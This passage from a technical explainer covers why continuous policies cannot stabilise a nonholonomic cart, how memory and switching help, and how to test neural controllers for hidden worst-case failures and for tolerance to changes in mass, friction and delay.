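The cart fails this condition because it can't produce a purely sideways velocity, z = (0, ε, 0), near the target heading. The first equation requires u₁ · cos θ = 0, and cos θ isn't zero near that heading, so u₁ must be. The second equation then gives a sideways velocity of 0 instead of ε. Therefore, no continuous policy that depends only on the current state can park the cart from every nearby position.

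A thought experiment with a conveyor belt shows why no continuous policy can park the cart. If one could, the target would lie inside a small region whose boundary the cart only ever crosses inwards. If the floor were a belt moving sideways slowly enough, the motion at the boundary would still point inwards. By a fixed-point theorem, a continuous motion that never leaves such a region has a state of rest inside it. To be at rest there, the cart would have to cancel the belt's motion by rolling directly sideways, which it can't do.

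Replacing the target point with a larger region, such as a bigger parking space, doesn't help. *Necessary conditions for feedback stabilization and safety* (2021) extends the condition from single points to many sets of states, including a solid ball around the target. It also shows that continuous policies face a similar obstacle when they must keep a system away from a dangerous set.

Sontag also describes a system that passes Brockett's test but has no continuous stabilising policy. *On necessary conditions for feedback stabilizability* (2026) notes that a later condition by Coron rules out more systems, but that Brockett's is easier to apply.

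Ordinary neural networks are continuous functions, so these results apply to them whatever their Lipschitz constant. A network may still park the cart from most starting positions.

### Switching rules, memory and randomisation

Brockett's condition does not apply to a policy that switches abruptly. Sontag describes a general theorem that if control signals can bring every state to the target without large detours, some policy based on the current state can do so too. That policy may need to be discontinuous, and the controller must sample often enough.

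But such a policy can be very sensitive to sensor errors. If the vehicle is slightly left of the switching line and the sensor places it slightly right, the controller steers it right, back towards the line. Repeated errors like this can hold it there. Sontag reports that, for a large class of systems that includes the cart, a memoryless policy can tolerate small sensor errors at arbitrarily fast sampling only if a continuous stabilising policy also exists. The cart has no continuous stabilising policy, so no memoryless policy can make it robust in this sense.

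A controller with memory can solve the problem by picking a side and keeping to it until the vehicle is clearly away from the line. If the position error is at most 1 centimetre, the vehicle must move 2 centimetres to make the next measurement unambiguous. At a sideways speed of 0.5 metres per second, this takes 0.04 seconds, so a controller making 50 decisions per second must keep its choice for two steps. In Sontag's theorem, the tolerable sensor error grows in proportion to this holding time, but holding an action for too long can make the loop unstable.

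*Global Asymptotic Controllability Implies Input to State Stabilization* applies a discontinuous policy to the nonholonomic integrator, a standard system closely related to the cart. With a suitable restriction on sampling, the policy tolerates action errors and small sensor errors. A continuous policy that varies with time can also stabilise some systems that no fixed continuous policy can.

Zou and colleagues use a policy that produces several Gaussian distributions, each with its own mean action and weight. The vehicle uses the mean of the distribution with the highest weight, so its action can jump between "left" and "right" where their weights cross, even if the network is continuous.

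Choosing a side at random with these weights would make the policy's action probabilities change smoothly with the state. But the vehicle must choose once and remember the choice, because if it chose again at every step, the left and right commands would largely cancel and it would drive into the obstacle.

### When comparing single states is the wrong test

*Policies with memory* can respond differently to the same observation, because their actions also depend on what came before. A test that replaces one observation and checks only the next action can miss most of the effect of observation errors. Suppose a controller adds up its observations and multiplies the sum by 0.01. A single error of 0.1 changes the next action by 0.001, but an error of 0.1 that lasts 1,000 steps changes the action by 1 by the end. A better test replays a recorded sequence with errors added and compares all the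 later actions with the original ones.

Resetting the memory or forcing a different action mid-run can also give misleading results. *Trajectory-Level Data Augmentation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Schmähling, Burkhardt and Windisch, 2026) describes this problem for scripted industrial procedures, such as lens alignment. These scripts track their own progress, so inserting even a better action can invalidate their assumptions and force a restart.

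For policies that output several steps at once, the comparison needs to cover all the actions that the robot will execute. Two sequences of eight actions could start with the same command and drift apart by 0.1 per step, so that the last commands differ by 0.7. Comparing only the first commands would show no difference. Averaging over a trace can also hide jumps between sequences, so these need a separate measurement. A robot that repeats one command for eight steps and then jumps by 0.8 has the same average change as one that moves steadily by 0.1 per step.

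In tasks with several good actions, harmless differences between actions can look serious. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) describes a toy model in which each state has a set of good actions that changes gradually from state to state, and the controller may pick any action in the set. For example, if the good torques range from 0 to 1 in one state and from 0.1 to 1.1 in a nearby one, a controller that picks 0 in the first and 1.1 in the second shows a large action deviation without performing any worse.

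Training with random motor errors can make such choices more consistent. If the error can reach 0.5, the only safe choices are 0.5 in the first state and 0.6 in the second, so the deviation falls from 1.1 to 0.1. If it can reach 0.6, neither state has a safe choice. *To Distill or Decide?* warns that noise this large may make the actions differ more and lower the reward, and that even moderate noise doesn't always help.

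A tester with a reliable value estimate could directly measure how much the expected return would fall if the robot used the neighbouring state's action. In the toy example, an action of 0.5 would not reduce the return in either state, while an action of 0 would fail in the second.

### Low-return runs behind a high average

The opposite mistake is to overlook serious failures because they are rare. In *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023) searched for runs in which a controller with a good mean return never settles at the target. They trained a deep network on the pendulum and derived simpler controllers from it, including short formulas and a ten-neuron network. They also tested a formula from earlier work by other researchers.

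The method has three stages:

1. An evolutionary search looks for the starting state that leads to the largest total penalty.
2. Newton's method looks for an exact repeating cycle near the run it found.
3. A computer-assisted proof checks that the cycle really exists and isn't a rounding error.

The proof uses interval arithmetic to account for rounding errors. The program shows that a correction step keeps every candidate cycle in a small neighbourhood inside it and moves the candidates closer together, so the neighbourhood must contain exactly one true cycle. If the search finds no cycle, the program instead tries to enclose the bad run step by step.

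The table shows the results in the simulator used for training.

| Controller | Mean return, 200 steps | Worst run found, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Deep network | −149 | −426 |
| Ten-neuron network | −157 | −927 |
| Formula from earlier work | −150 | −874 |
| New formulas | −165 and −207 | −9,870 |

The runs differ in length, but a balanced rod loses almost nothing in the extra 800 steps, so the columns are roughly comparable. Part of the deep network's gap may come from a difficult starting state.

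The figure of −9,870 equals −1,000 × π², the return when the rod hangs motionless at the bottom for the entire run. Both new formulas give zero torque there, so the smoothness score of that run would be perfect. The low return is less alarming than it looks, because near the bottom both formulas push in the direction of motion and a slight nudge would start the rod swinging.

Other failures can't be dismissed this way. Cyranka and colleagues proved that, under the formula with a mean return of −207, the rod can cycle forever in the training simulator without settling upright, so the return falls without limit as the run gets longer. When they changed only the numerical method that advances the simulation, the mean return of the formula from earlier work fell from −150 to −703, and the worst run they found scored −5,391. The deep network's mean return hardly changed, at −138.

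On a second task, in which a cart swings a pole upright, the deep network had good returns in the training simulator. When the researchers halved the time step and used a different numerical method, their search found a run with a total reward of about −396,000 over 2,000 steps, on a measure that also penalises speed. This evidence is only numerical, because the intervals grew too wide to prove the network's low returns. The cycles they did prove for the network were mild.

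They conclude that controllers with more parameters are more robust. The evidence for this is thin, since it comes from two small tasks and a handful of controllers, but it does show that controllers with nearly equal mean returns can have very different worst cases.

Averages miss these cases because bad starting states can be rare. A return of −2,000 from one start in a thousand lowers the mean only from −149 to −151, and most small tests never include that start. It is therefore worth searching for the worst start, reporting the lowest return found and repeating the test with a smaller time step.

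### Changed mass, friction and delay

Extra mass, worn joints or late commands can make a controller fail without changing its action deviation under sensor errors.

Take two policies that hold the pendulum near upright, with angle θ and angular velocity ω. The second reacts exactly twice as strongly as the first. With small angles and no torque limit, their tolerances are:

| | Torque −(6θ + 2ω) | Torque −(12θ + 4ω) |
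|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz constant | 6.3 | 12.6 |
| Longest tolerable delay | 0.24 s | 0.12 s |
| Largest tolerable mass (normally 1 kg) | 1.2 kg | 2.4 kg |

The smoother policy tolerates twice as much delay as the other policy, but it tolerates only a 20% increase in mass, compared with 140% for the other. Determining either limit from a policy's Lipschitz constant requires knowing the machine that the policy controls.

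An alternative is to state what the machine must do and look for the smallest change that makes it fail. *Investigating Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a controller that has to keep a pole upright on a cart and the cart near its starting point. The controller succeeds when each push has a force of 10 newtons but lets the pole fall when the force is 20 newtons.

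*Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers Against Deviations in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) defines a controller's tolerance as the largest set of changes in parameters such as mass, friction or steering strength under which every possible run still meets the specification. The specification is written in *signal temporal logic*, which can express rules such as "always stay between the boundaries" or "stop within three seconds". A constant policy would fail a rule that the rod must be upright within five seconds, and an engineer could add a limit on how fast the torque may change.

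Each run gets a number for how well it meets the specification, and a negative number means a violation. If a car must always stay within 0.5 metres of the centre line and strays at most 0.42 metres from it, the number is 0.08.

Computing the full set of tolerable changes is impractical for a neural controller, so the researchers search for the smallest change that causes a violation. An outer search selects changed parameters, and for each selection an inner search looks for the run that violates the specification most. The inner search's result guides the next selection, with priority given to small changes because they are more likely in practice. In the refined version, the outer search also uses the similarity between the worst runs of the changed and unchanged systems.

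The tests covered six simulated systems, with three searches per system and 10,000 simulations per search. The table shows the smallest harmful change found for four of the systems, measured as a distance between normalised parameters.

| System | Single combined search | Two-layer search | Two-layer, with similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0.300 | 0.285 | 0.256 |
| LunarLander | none found | 0.026 | 0.020 |
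| CarCircle | 0.143 | 0.102 | 0.068 |
| CarRun | 0.191 | 0.161 | 0.156 |

The distances depend on the range chosen for each parameter, so they don't show that the LunarLander controller is more fragile than the CartPole one. On the other two systems, the similarity measure made the result slightly worse.

The main weakness of such searches is that finding no violation may only mean the search was weak, as with attacks on sensors. In LunarLander, the single combined search found no violation, although a very small change was enough to cause one. The method also tests only the parameters that the engineer thought to vary.
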